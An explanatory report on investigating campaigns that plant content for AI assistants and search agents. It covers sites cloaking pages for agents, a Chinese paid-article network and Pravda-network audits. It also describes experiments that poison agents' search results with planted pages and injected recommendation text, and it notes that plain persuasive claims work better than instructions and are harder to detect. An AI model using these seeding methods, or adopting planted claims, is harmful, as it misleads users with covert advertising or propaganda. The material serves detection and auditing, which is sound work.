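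Anyone can declare an agent's name, so some sites refuse an imitation of an agent but serve the real one. When Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's real page fetcher to retrieve 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it, the fetcher received 77% of them. A site could also check network addresses and send false content only to genuine agents, in which case an outsider's imitation would never receive it. An investigator should therefore also ask the real assistant to open the page.

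Lane made a related mistake. *Time* appeared to block several agents from OpenAI and Anthropic when the requests came from a common command-line program. Requests using the same agent names from a different program received the articles and the advertisements. The site had apparently noticed that the first program's connection didn't match the agent it claimed to be. Lane recommends repeating any such test with a second, unrelated program.

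Investigators who suspect several sites should also compare the pages those sites send to agents with one another. Six review sites might show people six different reviews of Torvik but send agents the same paragraph. A text comparison would reveal this only if the investigator had identified as an agent when collecting the pages.

### Campaigns that contain only claims

The tests in this section would not flag a page with the claim that Torvik's boxes hold 40 kg, because it has no instruction or hidden text and every visitor gets the same copy. Promotional articles can poison an agent's memory this way, and with some models plain persuasion may even be more effective than an instruction.

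In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and altered one of the four about the brand Edifier. With the original documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the Edifier product among its top two recommendations in 26% of trials. The rate rose to 70% when the altered document contained persuasive material, such as an emotional story and a self-awarded first place, but fell to 8% when it contained an explicit instruction instead. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose in both cases, from 17% to 24% with persuasion and to 40% with the instruction.

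Each Claude Sonnet figure comes from only 50 trials, and newer models may behave differently. Paeng also gave the models the documents instead of letting them search. Still, an operator whose targets react like Claude Sonnet has reason to leave instructions out, because plain claims work better and are harder to detect.

Paeng's results also make it harder to work out who planted an instruction, because an instruction can hurt the product it promotes. When one document combined an instruction with persuasive material, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended the Edifier product, even though three unaltered documents about the brand remained. When a review of another brand replaced the altered document, the model recommended the product 28% of the time. Paeng warns that a company could exploit this by planting instructions in documents about a competitor. Hidden text that orders agents to recommend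 Torvik could therefore come from Torvik's marketing firm or from one of Torvik's rivals.

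## Mapping a paid article network that AI assistants cite

When a campaign's content contains only claims, investigators can trace it through the accounts that publish them. Tang and colleagues did this with a Chinese GEO network. Their crawler, GEOHunter, finds the accounts and collects their articles. To check whether AI assistants cite these articles, a second tool, GEOProbe, sends the assistants the buyers' questions that the articles answer and compares the cited pages with the collection. The researchers call an article that promotes a paying client a "placement".

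### Two articles known to be advertisements

No public list shows which accounts sell placements, so Tang and colleagues invented a company, ordered two articles about it from a commercial GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. One account was on Bilibili and the other on 360kuai, a platform owned by the search company Qihoo 360. Nobody else had a reason to write about a company that didn't exist, so both accounts must have worked for the vendor, directly or through a middleman.

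The search started from these two accounts, the seeds. The researchers also covered Baijiahao, starting with client names they had already found on Bilibili. They know the funding of only the two ordered articles, and they inferred everything else from how other accounts connect to the seeds.

GEOHunter's three platforms are also only part of the market. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) paid a vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic and got 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes. GEOHunter covers none of those five, although assistants often cite four of them.

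### Following client names from account to account

A placement has to name its client, and one account usually works for several clients. Client names therefore lead from one account to the next, in what researchers call a snowball search:

1. Collect the article titles of a known account and have a language model, GPT-4o mini, pick out names that could be clients.
2. Keep a name only if it refers to one company or product, matches the spelling in other placements, is what the article promotes and rarely appears in ordinary writing.
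3. Search the platform for the name and record every account that has it in an article title.
4. Decide which of these accounts belong to the network, and return to step 1 with each one accepted.

If a seed account had published an article titled "Which packaging supplier is the most reliable? Torvik leads the list", the second step would keep "Torvik" and discard "packaging supplier". The crawler also discards famous brands, because searching for one would return thousands of accounts with no connection to the vendor.

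To be accepted in the fourth step, an account must have published something in 2025 or later and show at least one of three signals:

- It names at least two of the clients.
- It has the same title as another account's article about the same client, or a very similar one.
- It posts about a client within a day of at least two other accounts that do so.

The rule is broad because it requires only one signal. A trade journalist who writes about Torvik and a competitor would meet it if both companies buy placements. Tang and colleagues set aside 51 accepted accounts that turned out to be genuine news outlets and excluded a separate group that advertised fake customer service hotlines.

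The choice of language model had a limited effect on which accounts were found. When the researchers repeated the first step with Claude Haiku 5.5, it proposed only 47% of the names they had searched, but those names led to 92% of the same accounts. Most accounts promote enough clients that a search can miss a few names and still find them.

Snowball searches can also move from one vendor's accounts to another's. If Torvik hires two vendors, a search for its name returns both vendors' accounts, and the crawler then follows the second vendor's other clients. Tang and colleagues describe the network they mapped as one operation, but they show only that its accounts share clients and publishing habits. That would also be true if several vendors with overlapping customers ran the accounts.

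### Deciding when to stop

For each search that returned at least five accounts, the researchers calculated the percentage of those accounts that were new members of the network. They stopped searching a platform when the average over the last five such searches fell below 15%. The final averages were 9.2% on Bilibili, 6.5% on 360kuai and 3.3% on Baijiahao.

A low share means that another search would probably add little, but it doesn't tell the investigator how many accounts are still missing. To estimate this, the researchers used Chao2, a method that ecologists developed to estimate how many species live in an area from repeated surveys. Each client name counts as a survey and each account as a species. In the simple form given in *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023), the estimated total is

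N = n + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here n is the number of accounts found, f₁ is the number found through only one client name, and f₂ is the number found through exactly two. If an investigator has found 100 accounts, 40 of them through one name and 20 through two, the formula adds 40² / 40, or 40 missing accounts, which means the investigator has found about 71% of the total. If only 10 of the 100 had been found through a single name, the formula would add 2.5, and the share found would be about 98%. Many accounts are probably still missing when many of those found came from only one name.

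GEOHunter found 2,397 of an estimated 3,639 accounts on Bilibili, or about 66%. Its estimated coverage was 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai. Baijiahao had the lowest share of new accounts when the search stopped but not the highest coverage, so the stopping rule is a poor substitute for estimating coverage.

These percentages are best read as upper limits. Chao's formula gives a minimum for the total, so the resulting coverage is a maximum, as *Knowing when to stop* (2025) notes when applying the formula to catalogues of Gregorian chant. According to *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, the estimate is unbiased only if the rarest species are about equally easy to detect. That is unlikely here, since an account with one small client is harder to find than one with forty.

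The snowball search probably inflates the coverage estimate further. Searching for a name taken from an account's own titles will almost certainly find that account again, so fewer accounts turn up only once and the estimate of how many are missing falls. The estimate also leaves out accounts that no client name leads to.

### What the network publishes

GEOHunter accepted 3,755 accounts on the three platforms. The search ended before the researchers had collected every account's articles, so most of their results describe 1,985 accounts. Those accounts had published about 733,000 articles, and the researchers classified 466,357 of them as placements. Most of the rest were reposted news and corporate announcements, which make an account look like a trade publication.

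The placement count is an estimate, because only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. The researchers classified about half by typical features of the title and another third with a text classifier, which was less than 60% confident about a third of the placements it labeled. A human annotator agreed with the final labels on 89% of 153 Bilibili articles, but most of those articles were placements, so two people labeling at random in the same proportions would agree about 77% of the time.

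This network promotes ordinary products, whereas earlier studies of Chinese search spam found mainly gambling, pornography and counterfeit goods. Among its 320 lesser-known clients, consumer goods account for 36% of placements, health products for 17% and financial services for 14%. The clients include makers of bicycles, dehumidifiers and cat food. They also include private hospitals and stock advisers, whose customers have more to lose from bad advice.

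The favored format is the listicle, an article that ranks or recommends products in a category and puts the client first. On most of the Bilibili accounts, listicles rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. The increase came mainly from new accounts, and older ones hardly changed what they wrote. Of the Bilibili accounts, 68% published a placement as their first article.

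One of them, which Tang and colleagues call Account A, has a name like a news outlet's. It has placed 915 articles for 44 clients since March 2024 but has only three followers. The network's Bilibili accounts have a median of nine followers, compared with 913 for the 11 genuine news outlets the researchers found there. An investigator who looked only at accounts with a sizable audience would have missed nearly all of the network's accounts there.

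### Evidence that the accounts work together

The researchers tested for coordination by measuring how often accounts promoted the same client in the same week. If an account posted about Torvik in ten weeks, and at least one other account also did so in six of those weeks, the first account's share would be 60%. Their null model shifted each account's posting calendar by a random number of weeks, wrapping any weeks that ran past the end back to the beginning. This preserved the gaps between an account's active weeks.

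For the median client on Bilibili, the share was 61.5% in the real data and 29.4% in the shifted data. Of the 175 clients tested, 98 exceeded chance at the 5% level, compared with about nine expected by chance, and 84 still did after correction for multiple tests. The evidence was weaker on Baijiahao, where 16 of 106 clients passed the corrected test, and on 360kuai, where none of 124 did.

The shifted calendars don't preserve seasonal patterns. Independent writers are also likely to review dehumidifiers in humid months, so a dehumidifier maker could exceed this baseline without a campaign. A better comparison would shift each account's calendar only within the season or include unrelated accounts that cover the same products.

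Reused titles also connect the accounts. Tang and colleagues identified 478 title templates with at least ten placements each, and several accounts used nearly all of them. The most common, a top-ten ranking of anti-wrinkle skincare, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Unrelated writers could write such a title, so its spread is at most weak evidence that the accounts are connected.

The paper's comparison with chance doesn't settle this. In the paper, 7.5% of placements had exactly the same title as an article on another account, against 0.09% of random pairs of titles on the same topic. But each placement had thousands of chances to match. At 0.09% per comparison, a title compared with 1,000 others would match at least one about 59% of the time.

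The copies between platforms are much harder to explain as coincidence. Across the 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles, the second copy typically appeared 32 minutes after the first, compared with 282 days if the dates had been random. One Baijiahao account had a name similar to the Bilibili seed's, and 16 of its 17 articles matched the seed's titles, with a median gap of half a minute.

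A 30-second gap is good evidence that one person or program runs both accounts. It doesn't prove deception, because many honest publishers post the same article on several platforms. But one of the accounts in this pair had published an article that the researchers paid for, so an honest explanation is less likely for this pair than for the other 362.

The campaign for one bicycle brand used 188 accounts, which published 1,185 placements under 716 titles between June 2024 and September 2026. Many of the placements described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. Each account published only about six articles about the brand on average over more than two years, so no single account would have looked particularly devoted to it.

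### Which assistants cited the network

In October 2026, the researchers asked nine assistants which products or services to choose in nine categories that the network's clients compete in. They put each question up to three times and checked 1,580 different pages that the answers cited. Because the network's articles also circulate as copies on other websites, they counted its pages in three ways:

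- The strict count includes only pages by an account in the network.
- The extended count adds pages whose title closely matches a network article about the same client, or whose byline names a network account.
- The broad count also includes any page that mentions the client.

The results were 4.5%, 7.2% and 20%. Removing genuine news outlets and false matches lowered the first two to 3.9% and 5.8%. The broad 20% figure includes independent coverage of the clients, so it is an upper limit on the network's share.

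A separate set of questions covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. For each client, the researchers recorded how often answers named the client and how often they named a leading brand in the same category. The last two columns of the table show these results. They exclude Metaso, which limited how many questions the researchers could ask.

| Assistant | Access | Strict | Extended | Broad | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leader |
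|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | Website | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | Website | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | API | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | API | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Website | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | Website | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | API | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | API | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
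| DeepSeek | Website | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

Wenxin accounts for most of the strict matches. Across the other eight assistants, the strict share is only about 1% and the extended share about 3%. Tang and colleagues write that every assistant they tested cites the network's articles, but for ChatGPT the only evidence is the broad count. None of the pages ChatGPT cited came from a known account or matched a known article, so it may have cited only independent coverage.

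Baijiahao, Baidu's own platform, supplied 27% of Wenxin's citations. Liu and colleagues found the same preference with different questions. In their test, Baijiahao was Wenxin's most cited source, with 20% of its citations, and none of the other nine assistants cited it.

Assistants cited a larger share of the network's accounts on Baijiahao, where followings are larger, than on Bilibili, which qualifies the finding about small audiences. Among accounts that had promoted the nine clients, assistants cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao and 4 of 391 on Bilibili. The median network account has nine followers on Bilibili and thousands on Baijiahao, though some of those thousands may not be real readers. An article can still reach an assistant without an audience, since Metaso cited Account A, which has three followers.

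The ChatGPT and Gemini results are weak evidence of what users of those products saw in October 2026, because the researchers used search tools built on older models (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Even a current model can behave differently outside its own product. For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues put 80 questions to ChatGPT's website and to OpenAI's API, 20 times each. Both used GPT-5.5, but the API cited only 13% of the pages that the website cited. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, GPT-5.4 mini cited 21 different web domains in English through the API, while ChatGPT cited 641.

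The study also leaves out Doubao, ByteDance's widely used assistant, because it blocks access from outside mainland China. After Liu and colleagues made their $14 purchase, Doubao cited one of the vendor's articles within an hour of publication and repeated invented details from it.

### Whether the articles changed the answers

Across the 14 long-running campaigns, assistants named the client in 52% of 334 answers, which looks high for little-known brands. They named the category leader in 68%, but the difference is not statistically significant after accounting for the tendency of answers to the same question to agree.

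But the comparison doesn't show how much the placements contributed, because nobody knows how often assistants would have named these clients without them. A category leader is the wrong control for estimating that, and a company similar in size to the clients that doesn't buy placements would be better. The researchers also based the wording of their questions on the placements' titles, which favored the clients.

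Answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited at least one page that mentioned it, and 15% of the time otherwise. The pages may have caused the mentions, but a brand with many real customers would appear more often in both web pages and answers even if the placements had no effect.

Tang and colleagues found no relation between how many placements a client published and how often it appeared in assistants' answers, although placements that worked reliably should have produced one. With only 14 clients, all of them heavy publishers, the test could have detected only a strong relation. They therefore asked assistants about 40 more clients with a wide range of publishing volumes, and again found no relation. The category mattered much more. Assistants named the clients in at least 79% of answers about exam preparation and home storage devices, for example, but in no more than 17%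 of answers about cat food and air conditioners. Neither publishing volume nor the strength of the category leader explained the difference between categories.

Publishing more articles can still help when nobody else writes about a subject, whereas a cat food brand competes with thousands of existing pages. Liu and colleagues published between one and 20 articles about each of six invented topics, and the number of citations rose from 24 for the topic with one article to 128 for the topic with 20. The topics differed, so some of the increase may have other causes.

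Single claims are easier to trace than brand names. In two of three answers about road bikes, Wenxin repeated the "one king and four queens" hierarchy with the client as king. Gemini also repeated the claim, citing a network article on Bilibili. Google AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. Tang and colleagues could not establish where the claim started, because a 2,630-character passage in one of the articles also appeared on a car website outside the network.

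The network's defensive articles were less successful. When asked whether a stock-advisory client was reliable, assistants mentioned its regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers, apparently because official records gave them a better source. But when the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one vendor that advertises through the network.

All of these results concern answers in new conversations, not anything the assistants stored in memory.

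### Testing the list of accounts

To check the membership rule, an annotator read the complete article lists of 72 Bilibili accounts without seeing which signals they had triggered.

| | Annotator: in the network | Annotator: not in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accepted | 60 | 5 |
| Rule rejected | 5 | 2 |

The rule's precision, the share of accepted accounts that belong to the network, is 60 out of 65, or 92.3%. Its recall, the share of network accounts that it accepted, is also 60 out of 65. Accepting every account in the sample would have given a similar precision, 65 out of 72 (90%), and a recall of 100%, because only seven accounts came from outside the network. The rule wrongly accepted five of those seven. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that seven are too few to measure how well it excludes ordinary accounts.

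The bottom row raises a different concern because five of the seven accounts the rule rejected belonged to the network. Across all of Bilibili, the rule rejected about a third of the recently active accounts it considered, but only a tenth of those in the sample. If most of the accounts rejected across Bilibili were also in the network, the true recall would be nearer 70%. Seven accounts are too few for a firm estimate, but the researchers could have learned much more by having the annotator read a hundred rejected accounts.

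The rule also makes some of the coordination findings partly circular. An account can enter the network because it posts about a client on the same day as others, so accounts in the network can be expected to post in the same weeks. Tang and colleagues repeated the synchrony test without the accounts that had qualified through this signal alone, and posting was still more synchronized than expected by chance for 101 of 174 clients. This answers much of the objection, but the test still included accounts that had qualified through both this signal and another. The findings about shared titles have the same weakness, because a copied title can also qualify an account. One solution would be to select accounts by their 2024 articles and test for coordination only in articles from 2025 onwards.

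Another useful check would be to order articles from several more vendors and see whether GEOHunter finds the accounts that publish them without being given those accounts in advance. The researchers would know these accounts' role for certain, which they can't from the annotator's labels.

### The March 2026 broadcast and the change of format

On March 15, 2026, the annual consumer rights program on Chinese state television exposed the GEO business. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, a republished text of the segment, describes how an industry insider made up a smart wristband called the Apollo-9 and used GEO software bought online to promote it. The software wrote more than ten articles with absurd claims, such as "quantum entanglement sensing", and posted two of them through accounts the insider had prepared.

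Two hours later, the insider asked an AI assistant about the Apollo-9 by name, and it repeated the invented claims. The insider then published 11 more articles over three days, of which eight posed as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a customer review. The insider varied the formats to give assistants different sources to check against one another. Two assistants then suggested the Apollo-9 when asked to recommend a health wristband, and placed it near the top. This test is more serious than the first because the question didn't mention the product.

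The demonstration was made for television, and the broadcaster's text omits the assistants' names and how many others failed to recommend the wristband. Still, nobody else had written about the Apollo-9, so the assistants must have got it from the planted articles. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), in its account of the segment, describes this kind of manipulation as embedding hidden instructions, but the broadcaster's text mentions no such instructions, and the articles it describes contained only claims. CGTN (2026), which belongs to the same state media group as the broadcaster, reports that some vendors also offered to plant false information about clients' competitors.

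The network's titles changed after the broadcast. Across the placements on most of the Bilibili accounts, rankings such as top-ten lists fell from 50% of titles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Titles phrased as a buyer's question, such as which brand to choose, rose from 14% to 22%. The comparison begins three months before the broadcast, so some of the decline in rankings may have happened before it. Among accounts active both before and after the broadcast, 60% used fewer rankings, but the median account changed little.

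The bicycle brand's campaign published rankings until the end of August, then mostly stopped within days. In early September, 71 of 80 placements took other forms, including articles that warned readers about misleading rankings and then gave the brand's "real" position. The switch coincided with a bulletin from China's internet regulator against GEO marketing, but Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the bulletin caused it. The client may have ordered something new. Of the 27 accounts that posted the new titles, 16 had posted rankings for the same brand in August.

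Tang and colleagues conclude from such changes that investigators should look for coordination between accounts instead of particular kinds of article. A filter trained on top-ten lists in December would have missed most placements by September. It would also have flagged many innocent pages, since only about three in ten of the cited pages with listicle titles had any connection to the network, even by the broad count. Meanwhile, the number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the broadcast, and the bicycle campaign continued through largely familiar accounts.

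The evidence for this conclusion is incomplete because the researchers did not compare how closely the accounts coordinated before and after March 2026. The broadcast had also drawn attention to ranked lists, which gave operators a reason to change their titles but not their schedules. Vendors could respond to timing tests by spacing out their articles. Keeping accounts from sharing clients would be harder, because a vendor would need a separate set of accounts for every customer.

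## Measuring whether planted pages reach agents' answers

After finding the accounts behind a campaign, investigators still need an audit to learn whether agents use what those accounts publish. They put a set of questions to AI assistants and check the answers for the campaign's pages and claims. The result depends heavily on the questions and on what counts as a match. GEOProbe's citation share ranged from 4.5% to 20% for the same answers, and audits of pro-Kremlin content have produced figures from 5% to 71%.

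### Designing an audit

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the false claim that Torvik's boxes hold 40 kg has reached people who ask assistants about packaging. The audit could go as follows:

1. Collect questions that real buyers ask, for instance from trade forums, before reading the campaign's articles.
2. Add control questions about a similar supplier that no campaign promotes, and about an invented supplier that nobody has written about.
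3. Ask every question several times, each time in a new conversation with memory turned off, and repeat the whole set on other days.
4. Record the product, model version, date, country and language, and whether the questions went through the website or the API.
5. Save each answer, its citations and a copy of every cited page.
6. Record separately whether the agent retrieved a campaign page, cited it, repeated its claim or rebutted the claim.

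Questions written after reading the articles tend to borrow their wording. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, avoided this in a test on medical supplements by adapting 460 questions from Reddit posts for an agent. The controls show how often an answer matches the campaign's claim for some other reason. If an assistant also gives a limit of 40 kg for the invented supplier, it is probably guessing, so the same figure for Torvik is weak evidence that it read the campaign's pages.

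One answer can count under several of the outcomes in step 6. An assistant may cite a campaign page but warn that Torvik's data sheet gives 25 kg, which is both a citation and a rebuttal. Another answer may repeat the 40 kg figure without linking to anything. Retrieval is the hardest outcome for outsiders to observe, because many products show only the sources they cite.

Repeated runs reveal how stable an answer is, but they are a poor substitute for more questions, because answers to the same question tend to agree. If the investigator asks each question m times, and answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, then N answers carry about as much information as

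N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, asking 20 questions 20 times each gives 400 answers that are worth about 38 independent ones. Asking 100 questions four times each also gives 400 answers, but they are worth 160.

Answers can also change within days. In *Taming the Machines*, Andreyeva asked the AI search engine Perplexity about a false story that Ukrainian investigators had found stolen Louvre jewels in the home of a friend of President Zelenskyy. Perplexity confirmed the story, but a week later it called the story an unverified rumor.

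### How leading questions inflate the result

A buyer might ask which packaging supplier suits a small firm, or whether Torvik is reliable. A leading question, such as "Why can Torvik's boxes hold 40 kg?", makes a match more likely because the agent will probably search for those words and find pages that contain them, and because the question presupposes the claim.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about claims spread by the pro-Kremlin Pravda network of news sites and counted the answers that linked to the network.

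| Type of question | Example | Answers with a link to the network |
|---|---|---|
| General | Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 0 of 96 |
| Taken from an earlier audit by NewsGuard | Whether Zelenskyy banned the social network Truth Social | 14 of 160 (9%) |
| Matched to a specific Pravda story | Whether the Pentagon supervises 13 bioweapons laboratories in Armenia | 20 of 160 (13%) |

An audit with only general questions would have found no chatbot citations of the network. But there were only three such questions, so the true rate for general questions may be above zero.

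In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of questions on the same subject. When they added two phrases from a planted page to a neutral question, the share of answers that used or linked to the page rose from 31% to 39%. But leading questions don't always raise the rate. Those that presupposed a conspiracy had the lowest rate of the five kinds tested, perhaps because such questions make models more cautious.

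Leading questions are still useful because people look up rumors they have heard. An audit should report the results separately, as a measure of what agents tell someone who has already encountered the claim.

### How investigators linked the Pravda sites

The Pravda network is the best-known case of suspected seeding. In February 2024, Viginum, the French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, exposed 193 of its websites. According to Andreyeva, a Crimean company called TigerWeb is behind them, and its head used to work for the firm that maintains the regional government's websites.

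Other evidence suggests a common operator. Several of the addresses that Alyukov and colleagues list are subdomains of a single parent domain, with prefixes such as "nato" and "usa". Creating a subdomain normally requires control of the parent domain, so a shared parent domain is stronger evidence than a shared hosting company. The sites also draw on the same material. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found in 2025 that the sites published about three million articles a year, almost all republished from pro-government Russian blogs and media.

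The group also found that the sites had almost no readers or followers, and concluded that their main purpose was to get propaganda into AI systems. Viginum had documented that links to the sites were systematically inserted into Wikipedia articles, which is another possible route. These findings don't show how often chatbots use the network.

### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated a Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives a fuller breakdown of the answers. Seven months later, Alyukov and colleagues published a much lower figure in a Harvard journal.

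| | NewsGuard audit | Harvard journal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 |
| Questions | Based on 15 false stories; full list not published | 13 published questions, five of them from NewsGuard |
| Answers | 450 | 416, from four runs in each of two cities |
| Repeated the false claim | 33% | 5% (21 answers) |
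| Linked to the network | 12% (56 answers) | 8% (34 answers) |

The audits differ far more on repeated claims than on links, so most of the gap must come from what the chatbots wrote about the claims or from how the researchers judged it. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and that it mixed claims the chatbots endorsed with claims they flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard published neither its full prompts nor its coding rules, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap these practices explain.

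The 5% figure is also a poor measure of the network's influence. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda site as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 but never linked to the network. It may have learned the claims in training or found them on other sites. It may also have guessed, since the prompts asked for a yes or no. Alyukov and colleagues think it unlikely that the chatbots invented the answers, because several gave the same false answers to the same questions.

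Copilot, by contrast, produced 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links. Most of the 34 treated the claims as unverified or disputed, but only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. The prompts asked every chatbot for a list of links, which may have produced more citations than ordinary users would see.

### Deliberate manipulation or a data void

The two teams also disagree about the cause. Sadeghi and Blachez describe a deliberate effort to get false claims into what chatbots retrieve. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The remark shows that some propagandists have this aim, but NewsGuard's public summary doesn't say that Dougan runs the network.

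Alyukov and colleagues instead blame data voids, which are questions with so little reliable content that a few poor pages can dominate the search results. They argue that successful manipulation would produce Pravda links across all kinds of questions, but they found links only for obscure ones. They add that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject. Operators trying to exploit data voids would presumably concentrate on obscure subjects.

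But these explanations are compatible. A data void explains why an agent retrieved a page, while the dispute about manipulation is about why somebody published it. An operator who publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without choosing them, and one who invents an event creates a void, because nobody else has covered it. The prediction about links across all kinds of questions fits a campaign that changed the models through their training data. A campaign that works through web search should succeed mainly where it has little competition, as the audit found.

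The audit is therefore good evidence against broad influence on well-covered subjects, but weak evidence about intent. To show intent, investigators would need something like a contract, internal messages or instructions to the writers.

The remedy also depends on whether planted pages reach an assistant through training data or through search. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the Pravda network from its training data. An assistant built on that model could still find the same pages through a search engine.

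### What newer audits find

Later figures vary just as widely. UTS (2025), an Australian university, published an informal test in November 2025 in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers. Publicity may have filled the gaps in coverage of those claims, so an audit that reuses well-known questions could underestimate the problem. Andreyeva reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found pro-Kremlin narratives or links to relevant sources in 18% of answers from four chatbots.

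In 2026, the British think tank Demos tested five models in English, French and German on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organization. The European Union and the United States have sanctioned the foundation. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected or debunked them in some way. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) gives a sample of about 3,000 answers.

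OpenAI objected that Demos had tested an API-only model that OpenAI had since retired. Mistral, a French AI company, similarly distinguished the raw model in the test from its finished product. These objections limit the results to the versions tested but don't invalidate them. Many people use those companies' products in other forms.

The highest figures come from GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). GDI, which studies disinformation, chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. Using a newer model evidently does not solve the problem when few other sources are available.

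Some reports about chatbots and Russian propaganda concern openly state-run outlets rather than planted pages. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) covers an investigation into whether chatbots give users content from RT and Sputnik.

None of these audits estimates how often ordinary users receive planted claims. That would require a representative sample of real questions, which only the companies running the assistants have.

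### One planted page on the live web

An audit examines pages that already exist, so it can't show what an assistant would have answered without them. In an experiment, researchers plant the pages themselves and can compare the assistant's answers with and without them.

Guerra and colleagues wrote 56 web pages, each about a different invented claim, term or conspiracy. One page explained why small aircraft at an air show were always red. They put the pages online, waited 25 days and then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each one three times, in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. They collected 504 answers.

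The assistant cited the planted page, used its content or at least listed it as a source in 31% of the answers. The rate was 56% for pages on a domain more than six years old, 29% for pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google, and zero for pages on new sites they had not submitted. Adding statistics, citations and other features that GEO vendors recommend made no detectable difference.

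Skeptical questions barely lowered the rate, to 28%, but they made warnings more common. After a skeptical question, 41% of the answers that used or cited the page included a warning, compared with 16% after a neutral one. Overall, 22% of the 504 answers included planted content without a warning, which is a better measure of harm than the 31%.

Every question in this experiment contained the invented term or claim, so the results apply to people who have already heard of the red aircraft and look them up. They don't show how often an assistant would bring up the subject unprompted.

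### Planted comments and deep-research agents

Zhang and colleagues tested deep-research agents, which split a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. Their 176 questions covered 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants, and didn't name the product or business being promoted. For each agent and topic, they picked the user-generated page, often a Reddit thread, that had appeared most in earlier runs. They then edited that page's search result, adding about 13 words that recommended an invented product or business. They made the edit inside their own software, so nothing appeared on Reddit.

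The probability that a report mentions the invented business is

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

because no report mentioned it unless the agent had received the altered text.

| Agent | Exposure | Mention, if exposed | Mention, all runs | Mention, all runs, with three altered pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% | 41% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% | 46% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% | 33% |

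The paper's abstract gives the 38% to 51% range, which excludes runs where the search never returned the page. Even the lower figures are probably higher than a real operator could expect. The researchers chose the pages from the agents' own search records, and the text always appeared in the search engine's short preview. When they instead put a longer passage at the end of three full Reddit threads, the agents mentioned the business in 18% to 31% of runs. All three agents also used GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024.

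The topic affected the results as much as the choice of agent did. Questions about canceling a cable contract often led agents to the same few threads. Questions about weight-loss supplements almost never did, so that topic had no good page to alter. The agents were also more likely to recommend an invented roadside assistance service than an invented cryptocurrency. In the separate test, which used 460 supplement questions about a wider range of products, the agent mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

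Commercial agents differ in how exposed they are to planted pages. Pages with user-generated content supplied 12% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only three of 748 (0.4%) in OpenAI's Deep Research. The researchers could not test the attack on either, because the searches run on the companies' own servers.

### Whether more sources help a campaign

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced the first search result or the first three with planted ones, and also ran every question without planted results. They counted an answer as a success for the planted results only if it recommended the promoted product or service. Success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

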